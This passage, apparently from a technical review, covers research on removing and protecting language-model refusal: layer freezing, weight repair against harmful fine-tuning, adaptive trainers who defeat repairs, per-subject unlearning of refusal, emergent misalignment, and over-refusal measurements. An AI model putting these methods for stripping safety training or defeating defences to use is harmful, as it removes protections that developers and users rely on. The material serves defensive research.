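| Yi 1.5 9B | 40 of 48 | 91–93% | 0–1% | 36–40 | 43 |

In a separate set of runs, the refusal rate was at most 4%, so freezing did almost nothing to preserve explicit refusals. In Llama, the layers that had been able to produce refusals from clean activations at layer 15 could no longer do so, and clean activations had little effect until layer 27 or 28.

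Some of this movement in recovery depth is unavoidable because the frozen layers are identical in the original and damaged models. Swapping activations there changes nothing, so the recovery depth has to lie above them. In Tulu, the move from layer 15 to layer 17 is close to the smallest possible. The move in Llama is more informative because the damage could have been confined to layer 18 but was not.

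Lee and colleagues therefore varied the number of frozen layers in Llama. When they froze only layers 0–5, the recovery depth stayed at 15. Freezing layers 0–17 moved it to 27 or 28, and freezing layers 0–23 moved it to about 29 or 30. So this kind of training led to the original location whenever those layers were free to change, but when they were frozen, changes in other layers had the same effect on refusal.

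The researchers also tested freezing the bands of middle layers that *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* proposes. That paper had tested the defence by training models on ordinary instructions and on data containing hidden triggers. The researchers instead trained the four models with published bands on harmful requests and answers. Even with the bands frozen, the models then refused between 0% and 19% of harmful requests, down from at least 93%. Freezing an equally wide band elsewhere worked about as well.

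Wei and colleagues reported a similar failure in 2024, for scattered weights instead of whole layers. They froze the weights that scored highest for safety in Llama 2 7B chat and fine-tuned the rest on harmless examples, which can also weaken refusal. With 10 examples and 67% of the weights frozen, the model failed to refuse 23% of harmful requests, compared with 53% when nothing was frozen. With 100 examples, it failed to refuse 89%, compared with 94%. They suggest that fine-tuning builds new routes around the frozen weights, which fits what Lee and colleagues later saw in Llama.

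### Where freezing helped

Refusal counts understate the effect of freezing. A separate safety classifier rated 89–95% of OLMo 2 13B's responses unsafe after unrestricted harmful training, but only 23–63% after training with the early layers frozen. The improvement was much smaller in Llama, from 94–98% to 89–92%. Freezing the same number of layers at the end of the network instead barely reduced the share of unsafe responses.

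Across all six models, the share of responses that the classifier rated safe but that contained no stock refusal rose from 7% to 30% with freezing. Two thirds of these responses contained a legal or ethical warning. One model, asked to teach cyberbullying, replied that it is better to be kind to people online. Like Qwen3 4B with its 50 neurons silenced, these models sometimes stopped using stock refusals but still did not comply with the request.

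Freezing also preserved ordinary refusals when the training data contained very few harmful examples. In Llama, training on five harmful examples cut the refusal rate to 5% or less without freezing, but the rate stayed at 91% to 96% with freezing. Freezing still worked with ten examples but no longer worked with 25.

A company that lets customers fine-tune its model is more likely to meet a few harmful examples mixed into useful data. Lee and colleagues simulated this with sets of 100 examples:

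| Share of harmful examples | Refused, nothing frozen | Refused, early layers frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0–10% | 74–92% |
| 15% | 0–2% | 8–14% |
| 35% | 0–2% | 0–4% |

The model with frozen layers learned the intended task almost as well as the unrestricted one, so freezing could be a worthwhile protection against accidental contamination. But 5% of 100 examples is only five harmful ones. If the number of harmful examples matters more than their share, as the results with purely harmful data suggest, a much larger set that is 5% harmful could still remove refusal.

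The OLMo models were exceptions of another kind, because they still refused most harmful requests when training could change only the last layer. Lee and colleagues first trained six models on 100 harmful examples with all but the last four layers frozen. OLMo 2 13B still refused 57% to 69% of harmful requests, while the other five models refused at most 16%. When only the last layer could change, OLMo 2 13B refused 90% to 96% and OLMo 2 7B refused 66% to 73%, while the other four models refused 13% or less.

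Even OLMo 2 13B resisted only when the free layers were at the end. When the first four layers were free instead, its refusal rate fell to between 1% and 3%, and none of the six models stayed above 32%. A defence that freezes only a band of middle layers leaves those early layers exposed.

### Repairing the weights afterwards

A developer who still has the original model can instead compare it with the damaged one and try to undo the harmful part of the change. Lee and colleagues did this for each weight matrix by splitting the change $\Delta W$ into simple components:

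$$\Delta W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\top} + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^{\top} + \sigma_3 u_3 v_3^{\top} + \dots$$

Here $v_i$ is the input pattern a component detects, $u_i$ is the vector it writes and $\sigma_i$ is its size. The components are ordered from largest to smallest, and the repair removes the first two. If a change had components of sizes 5, 3 and 1, only the component of size 1 would remain, and the matrix would be much closer to the original.

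This brought refusal back to between 76% and 100% in four models that had been trained briefly under one set of conditions. Removing two random components never brought it above 26%. That comparison somewhat favours the repair, because random components are usually smaller and removing them undoes less of the training. The repaired models refused 0.8% of harmless prompts that look harmful, compared with 3.5% for the original models, so the repair did not make them over-cautious.

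The repair was less reliable in Llama 3.1 8B under other training conditions. The share of normal refusal it recovered fell from 99% to 74% with one ordinary change to the training and to 35% with another, though neither change was intended to defeat the repair. It recovered none against a trainer who knew how it worked. The method relies on the damage to refusal lying mostly in the largest components, which is not guaranteed.

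Lee and colleagues also compared this approach with one based on *Safe LoRA* (2024), which uses the weight differences between a base model and its aligned version to decide which parts of an update to keep. After ordinary harmful training, the Safe LoRA-based method restored more refusal than shrinking the whole update to the same size. After training designed to defeat the repair, shrinking the update restored as much refusal, so the comparison with the base model added nothing.

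*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* gives a reason to expect limits of this kind. Models were trained on mathematics problems mixed with harmful examples, and the parts of the update that lay along alignment's main weight changes were then removed. This made the models less harmful but also worse at mathematics, and their mathematical ability fell more steeply than when random parts were removed. The main alignment changes seem to lie where any training has a large effect, whether useful or harmful.

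### Five checks for a defence

From these failures Lee and colleagues drew five checks that a developer should make before basing a defence on a location.

1. **Test against someone who knows the defence.** Freezing looked effective in the earlier work partly because nobody there was training specifically against refusal.
2. **Report where the defence stops working.** A test with five harmful examples alone would have made freezing look like a success in Llama, and a test with 100 alone would have hidden its use against accidental contamination.
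3. **Measure harmless requests as well.** When the researchers added a refusal direction back into a damaged Qwen model, it refused 98% of harmful requests. It also refused 66% of plainly harmless ones, of which the original model had refused none.
4. **Compare with an equally large change that ignores the location.** Freezing the same number of layers elsewhere, or shrinking an update by the same amount, shows whether the location is doing any of the work.
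5. **Give the developer a way to see when the defence has failed.** Lee and colleagues built a detector that looked for unusual patterns in the weight update. It flagged only 3 of 14 failed repairs, all three from deliberate attempts to defeat the repair. Ten of the 11 it missed came from ordinary harmful training.

Most of these checks would suit any defence. The fourth tests uniqueness, so it is the most relevant to localisation. A defence that passed all five could still fail in other ways, since the study used one collection of harmful examples and at most 100 at a time. It also used only one model to test the repair against a trainer who knew about it.

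### Restoring, changing and protecting

Restoring refusal, changing it and protecting it make different demands on a location. Let $\theta$ be a model's weights, $R(\theta)$ the rate at which it refuses harmful requests, and $S$ some part of the model, such as a band of layers. An engineer can change refusal through $S$ if

$$R(\theta + e) \neq R(\theta) \quad \text{for some edit } e \text{ inside } S.$$

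Freezing $S$ protects refusal only if

$$R(\theta + e) \approx R(\theta) \quad \text{for every edit } e \text{ outside } S \text{ that someone might make.}$$

A single successful edit to $S$ shows that refusal can be changed there, but freezing $S$ protects refusal only if no edit elsewhere can change it. If refusal can be weakened from many places, researchers will easily find somewhere to change it but may find nowhere worth freezing. Eswar and colleagues installed refusal by zeroing chosen rows, and *NeST* (2026) strengthens it by training only selected neurons. Neither result implies that freezing the same rows or neurons would preserve refusal.

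Restoring refusal needs only a point from which the rest of the damaged model can still work correctly. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for such a point after fine-tuning on harmless data. In a Llama model given extra safety training, fine-tuning on 100 ordinary instruction examples raised the rate of unsafe responses to harmful requests from 0% to 59.6%. Signs of refusal still strengthened through the damaged model's layers, but signs of compliance strengthened more. Copying the original model's activations into the final layer at the start of the reply restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusal words.

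The team concludes that the final layer's computation is the main cause of the change, but the patch alone doesn't show that. The activations leaving the final layer already determine the model's next word, so copying them transfers nearly all of the decision, whichever layers produced it. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by looking for the shallowest layer that worked, though even that did not predict protection.

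Guo and colleagues' other results show that refusal can be much easier to restore than to protect. Making the damaged model begin its reply with a refusing phrase cut the rate of unsafe responses from 59.6% to 2.1% without changing any weights. Further training on ten safety examples cut it to zero, but the accompanying tests of general ability would not show whether the model had also begun to refuse harmless requests. A method meant to protect refusal by limiting how fine-tuning can change the weights held the unsafe rate to 11% after 100 ordinary examples, but the rate rose to 31% after 5,000.

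Localisation can still suggest where to try editing refusal. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) compared two ways of correcting AI agents' mistakes, training only a band of layers chosen by causal tests and training every layer. It found no general rule for when the narrower edit works better. An engineer would do better to try the same edit at several locations, including some that no localisation method identifies, and compare both the change in refusal and the side effects.

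## Can refusal be unlearned on one subject alone?

A developer may want a model to refuse less on one subject without changing its behaviour on others. A medical assistant that won't answer questions about drug doses is of little use to a nurse, but its developer would still want it to refuse to help with fraud. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) give the example of medical chatbots in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, and note that retraining a model for each such use would be expensive.

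Security work raises the same problem, because looking for a flaw to fix it resembles looking for one to exploit. In August 2026 OpenAI released a cybersecurity model to approved users only. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* describes it as highly compliant with authorised research into software vulnerabilities. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced another cybersecurity model in November, trained to stay within the scope researchers set.

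Earlier evidence is mixed on whether an edit can be this selective. Joad and colleagues found that the refusal direction for each category hardly changed when they recomputed it from different prompts, so the differences between categories are real. But steering along any of these directions had much the same effect.

### Training a model away from a response

Mushtaq and colleagues used negative preference optimisation (NPO), which *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced for removing private or copyrighted text from a model. NPO trains the model only on unwanted responses, making each one less likely than it was in the original model. To unlearn refusal, the developer treats refusals as the unwanted responses.

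An older method, gradient ascent, also makes unwanted responses less probable, but its updates stay just as strong after a response has become very unlikely. Zhang and colleagues found that this quickly ruins a model, which begins to write gibberish. They proved that a model moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly with NPO, whose updates shrink once a response is much less probable than it was originally. On a benchmark of invented author biographies, NPO-based methods could make a model forget half of the material, while earlier methods had difficulty removing a tenth.

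NPO alone gives the model no example of what to write instead. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) points out that a model can satisfy the objective by making unrelated words more probable, without any meaningful unlearning. So a model trained this way could stop using its usual refusals and still not help.

### Two subjects in two models

Mushtaq and colleagues unlearned refusals about cybersecurity and about physical safety in separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They tested every copy on seven subjects and had another language model judge the responses. The table gives the percentage of responses counted as refusals, except in three rows. The bias and toxicity rows give the percentage of responses that the judge found free of bias or toxicity, and the last row gives accuracy on a broad test of knowledge.

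| Subject tested | Mistral, original | Mistral, cybersecurity unlearned | Mistral, safety unlearned | Qwen, original | Qwen, cybersecurity unlearned | Qwen, safety unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67 | 6 | 10 | 93 | 10 | 13 |
| Physical safety | 94 | 64 | 37 | 98 | 91 | 18 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 94.5 | 39.5 | 100 | 94.5 | 62 |
| Toxicity | 100 | 99 | 96.5 | 100 | 100 | 71 |
| Medical and legal | 46 | 40 | 17 | 42 | 42 | 33 |
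| Privacy | 28 | 28 | 9.5 | 32 | 32 | 25 |
| Sensitive content | 23 | 24 | 17 | 35 | 25 | 7 |
| General knowledge | 59.1 | 59.4 | 58.0 | 71.7 | 71.5 | 71.5 |

Unlearning cybersecurity refusals came fairly close to affecting that subject alone. Cybersecurity refusals fell from 67% to 6% in Mistral and from 93% to 10% in Qwen, and most other scores moved by only a few points. The main side effect was on physical safety, where refusals fell from 94% to 64% in Mistral but only from 98% to 91% in Qwen.

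Unlearning safety refusals had much wider effects. In Mistral, cybersecurity refusals fell from 67% to 10%, almost as low as when cybersecurity was the target, and the bias score fell from 96.5% to 39.5%. Scores on general-knowledge questions barely changed, so the models were not broken overall. However, the scores were stable partly because Mushtaq and colleagues kept only versions that lost little accuracy on a sample of those questions.

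Falls in refusal rate are hard to compare when they start from different levels, because the same underlying change lowers a rate of 67% by more points than a rate of 98%. Converting the rates to positions on a normal curve, as Gupta and Tanwisuth did, makes the comparison fairer. On that scale, unlearning safety lowered cybersecurity refusals about 90% as much as safety refusals in both models. Unlearning cybersecurity lowered safety refusals 60% as much as cybersecurity refusals in Mistral and 26% as much in Qwen. Qwen's fall from 98% to 91% is therefore larger than it looks, though a few responses can change the result considerably when rates are so close to 100%.

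The difference may not be due to the subjects themselves. Unlearning safety may have spread further because its examples were more varied, since the safety requests came from several benchmarks and the cybersecurity requests all came from one. The cybersecurity test also used the same benchmark as the training, so the fall to 6% doesn't show that Mistral would answer other kinds of security question. Mistral still gives the cleaner comparison, because in Qwen Mushtaq and colleagues used a less restricted form of training for safety than for cybersecurity. They report no repeat runs for either model.

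The spread also occurs when fine-tuning replaces NPO. Fine-tuning Mistral on harmful answers to safety requests lowered its cybersecurity refusals to 17% and its bias score to 45%. Unlearning doesn't require harmful answers, and it lowered Qwen's general knowledge score by 0.2 points, compared with 6.2 for fine-tuning.

Unlearning can also weaken refusal when refusal isn't the target. *Revocable Learned State via Process Sidecars* (2026) reports that removing an unrelated secret from a model damaged its refusals, and that NPO did less damage than gradient ascent. Similar general damage could explain some of the spread in Mistral and Qwen. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because unlearning refusal on cybersecurity in Mistral left refusal on bias and privacy almost unchanged. A third copy that had unlearned something harmless would have been a useful control.

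### What the retain set recovered

Mushtaq and colleagues then repeated the safety experiment with a retain set of ordinary helpful answers and refusals on the other subjects. In Mistral, this brought cybersecurity refusals back to 69.5%, slightly above the original 67%. The bias score rose only from 39.5% to 56.5%, recovering 30% of its loss, and medical and legal refusals recovered about a third of theirs. Safety refusals stayed fairly low, at 41%.

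Qwen recovered less on cybersecurity, where its refusals rose from 13% to 55%, making up about half of the loss. The bias score regained a fifth of its loss, and privacy refusals did not rise. Safety refusals were 16%, slightly lower than without the retain set. Mushtaq and colleagues tried retain sets of several sizes and report the best results, so a developer using a retain set for the first time might do worse.

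A retain set may teach new refusals as well as preserve old ones. When the researchers added the same kind of set to fine-tuning on harmful answers, Mistral refused 99% of cybersecurity requests, far more than the original model did. The retain set covered the subjects in the test, so its success is weak evidence about subjects it leaves out. Leaving one subject out of the set and then testing it would show whether the edit had become narrower or the training had only produced refusals on the subjects in the set.

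Recovery can also depend on superficial features of the examples. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that models misaligned by narrow fine-tuning seemed to recover after a few good examples, but that differences in response length explained most of the apparent recovery. Refusals are often much shorter than answers, so the retain-set experiment is worth repeating with response lengths matched.

### Refusals written as code

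Mushtaq and colleagues first tried to make Qwen unlearn its safety refusals with a low-rank update, which adds to each chosen weight matrix a change built from a limited number of simple patterns. The refusal rate stayed high throughout training, but the form of some refusals changed. The original model answered a question about putting a fork in a wall socket with a warning never to do it. The trained model instead produced a web server's error page stating that access was forbidden. In response to another question about an obviously dangerous act, it produced a short program whose only output was "False".

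The researchers then trained all of Qwen's weights, which brought safety refusals down to 18%. A low-rank update can also alter every weight in a matrix, and is limited mainly in the variety of changes it can make. The result therefore doesn't show that these refusals are spread across too many weights for a small edit to reach.

Low-rank updates also worked for Qwen's cybersecurity refusals, and Wei and colleagues greatly weakened refusal in Llama 2 by removing a small share of its ranks. The failure on safety may be due more to the training objective than to the low-rank updates. NPO penalised the original wording, and an error page avoids that wording without giving any help. Similarly, when Liu, Li and Wu silenced 50 neurons in Qwen3 4B, the model replaced stock refusals with warnings.

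To learn about localisation from such training, researchers would have to keep the form of the update the same and vary where in the model they apply it. For example, they could allow updates of equal rank in the early, middle or late layers, then compare how much refusals on the target subject fall and how far the change spreads to other subjects.

### Do similar subjects change together?

Mushtaq and colleagues suggest that an edit spreads to subjects the model represents similarly. They computed a vector for each of the two target subjects from the original model's activations at layer 5, then measured how closely it matched the activations for prompts on other subjects. In Mistral, the cybersecurity vector was most similar to safety prompts, and the safety vector overlapped with every other subject. The edits' spread to other subjects roughly followed these similarities.

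This idea is reasonable but has little evidence so far. The experiment covered only two target subjects and two models, and the match is a correlation at one layer. Mushtaq and colleagues chose layer 5 because Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025) had used it in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* to study what leads models to refuse. But Lee and colleagues used a small Gemma model, and in their limitations section they call the choice of layer arbitrary and "unprincipled".

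The scores also don't fit the explanation perfectly. If the safety vector overlaps with every subject in Mistral, toxicity refusals should have fallen sharply too, but they fell only from 100% to 96.5%. Medical and legal refusals fell by almost two thirds in Mistral and by a fifth in Qwen. Similarity might explain this difference between the models if they represent the subjects differently, but that would need to be shown.

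Research on emergent misalignment offers broader support. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models on insecure code or bad advice and asked a judge to rate how evil their answers to other prompts were. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each prompt's activations were from the average for the training data. Prompts closer to that average tended to draw more evil answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evil rating across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This average uses the best layer for each combination, but the relationship held across many layers.

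Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that prompt activations recorded before fine-tuning could predict 20–50% of the variation in alignment scores afterwards. Similarity in a model's activations therefore seems to matter, but much of the variation has other sources. Neither team measured refusals after unlearning.

Requests can also be similar in form rather than subject. When Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, while keeping the content, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%. The cybersecurity and safety requests in Mushtaq and colleagues' experiment may have differed in both form and subject. If form matters for refusal too, unlearning refusal on everyday safety questions could affect other everyday questions more than technical questions about safety.

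A stronger test would choose the subjects in advance. Researchers could measure how similar a dozen subjects are at every layer, predict which would lose refusals together, and only then do the unlearning. They could also rewrite the same requests in several formats to separate the effect of format from that of subject.

### Why training finds the general solution

Similarity may explain where an effect spreads, but the model could still have learned a narrower rule, such as refusing less only when the request is about cybersecurity. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models learn a broad or narrow rule in the case of emergent misalignment. It finds that a model can learn to misbehave on the narrow task alone if training includes a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how far one set of predicted probabilities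 is from another.

The general solution fitted the training data better than the narrow one, held up better when the researchers perturbed it, and had more influence on the model's predictions for text like its pretraining data. The experiments in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* are consistent with this, since varying the learning schedule did not produce a solution that fitted the data equally well but spread much less.

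A small example shows how a narrow solution can exist without training finding it. Suppose a model's refusal score on subject $k$ is

$$s_k = 2a + b_k$$

where $a$ is a weight that all subjects share and $b_k$ is a weight for that subject alone. The shared weight counts double, and ordinary training changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the score. A step that lowers the cybersecurity weight by 1 therefore lowers $a$ by 2. The score for cybersecurity falls by $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, but the score for every other subject falls by 4.

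Lowering the cybersecurity weight by 5 and leaving $a$ alone would lower the cybersecurity score by the same amount without changing the other scores. But the squared changes would add up to 25, compared with $2^2 + 1^2 = 5$ for the general solution, so training that minimises this sum will not produce it. A retain set adds a penalty for lowering the other scores, so $a$ falls less and the cybersecurity weight falls more.

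Real models have many partly shared components, and Soligo and colleagues studied harmful answers, so applying their result to refusal is an inference. They report that models fine-tuned on different data arrive at the same direction for misalignment, but the generality of this result is disputed. Li, Dai and colleagues found similar directions among datasets with a similar format. In an OLMo model, the directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a cosine of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on medical advice made its misalignment worse. A solution that looks general may therefore cover only a family of similar prompts, which would be more encouraging for a developer who wants to change a model's behaviour on one subject.

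### Does refusing less count as misalignment?

Mushtaq and colleagues call the spread to other subjects emergent misalignment. That term usually refers to harmful answers to harmless questions, but most of their tests count how often a model declines a sensitive or harmful request. A model that declines less often may simply be doing what people ask. Some of the lost refusals were mistaken in the first place. After Qwen unlearned safety refusals, its over-refusal rate fell from 51.5% to 10.5%.

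The bias result is harder to excuse, because the answers are bad whatever one thinks about refusal. The test includes questions such as which of two people, described only by their religion, probably planted a bomb, where a sound answer is that nobody can tell. After Mistral had unlearned safety refusals, the judge rated 60.5% of its answers on this test as biased or toxic, up from 3.5%. No developer of a medical assistant would want this side effect.

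The judge that produces the safety score counts a harmless answer to a dangerous question as a refusal, so a model that says never to put a fork in a socket is scored as refusing. A fall in this score might mean that the model has stopped lecturing people, or that it has stopped giving them sound advice. For privacy, medical and legal requests, a fall could also be an improvement or a loss, depending on which requests the model began to answer.

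Calling every drop in refusal misalignment assumes that the original model was right to refuse, but over-refusal is one reason to unlearn refusals. Reporting the spread of lost refusals to other subjects separately from bad answers would be clearer. Testing the edited models on the harmless, open-ended questions used in other studies of emergent misalignment would show whether they had also become more broadly misaligned.

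### Adding refusal on one subject

Adding refusal on one subject has similar problems. In *C-ΔΘ*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) added refusals in one category at a time by changing less than 5% of a model's weights. They located weights in the MLPs' output matrices that favoured refusal over compliance, and edited only those. Unlike conditional steering, this edit needs no extra software while the model runs.

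In Llama 3.1 8B, the edit for crime raised refusals of harmful crime requests from 42% to 84%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose only from 1.2% to 2.6%. After an edit to the same kind of weights without the restriction, the model refused about as many harmful requests (86%) but also refused 15.4% of harmless ones. The difference matters because, in Zong and colleagues' experiments, transplanting MLP weights transferred both over-refusal and justified refusals.

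The edit distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones much better than it distinguished one subject from another. On a separate benchmark, the version edited for crime also refused every request in a group covering legal advice, up from 65%, and 90% of health requests, up from 50%. Some of these additional refusals may be welcome, since a cautious developer might want the benchmark's requests refused, but the edit did not limit the change to crime.

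The selected components also overlapped across categories. The average Jaccard overlap between pairs of categories was 0.57, compared with about 0.11 for random sets of the same size. Two equal-sized sets with an overlap of 0.57 share about 73% of their members. Kasliwal and colleagues conclude that the categories use a largely shared part of the network.

To check whether location matters, they repeated the edits on the components that their method had ranked lowest. Location clearly mattered in Llama, where editing the highest-ranked components produced 20 percentage points more refusal of harmful requests on average. In Gemma 3 4B, the difference was less than 4 points. For health requests in Gemma, editing the lowest-ranked components produced more refusals than editing the highest-ranked ones, though with more over-refusal. Each result comes from a single training run.

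### What a precise edit would have to demonstrate

A precise edit has to distinguish legitimate requests from harmful ones within the target subject, as well as distinguish that subject from others. A medical assistant should answer a nurse's question about a safe dose and still refuse to help with a poisoning. Mushtaq and colleagues treated any fall in refusals on the target subject as success, and did not report separate refusal rates for its legitimate and harmful requests. A developer would need both rates, measured on requests from a different source than the training examples. Someone should also read the replies to the legitimate requests to check that they help.

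The edited model should still refuse what the original refused on all other subjects, including those missing from the retain set. This is hard to establish. If a model refuses 96.5% of 200 prompts both before and after an edit, and we treat the two tests as independent samples, the uncertainty in the difference is about 3.6 percentage points either way. Using the same prompts in both tests and comparing the log-odds of refusal would reveal smaller changes.

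The edited model should also do no worse than the original on harmless prompts that look harmful, on open-ended harmless questions and on general ability. Kasliwal and colleagues found that knowledge scores stayed within 1.5 points of the original in the two models they examined most closely, but the ability to follow detailed instructions fell by as much as 8.5 points in Llama. A single test of general ability can easily miss such a drop.

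A developer who claims that the edit works because of its location also needs to run the uniqueness test, comparing rival edits at the same success rate on the target subject. Otherwise a weaker edit could look more precise only because it changed less.
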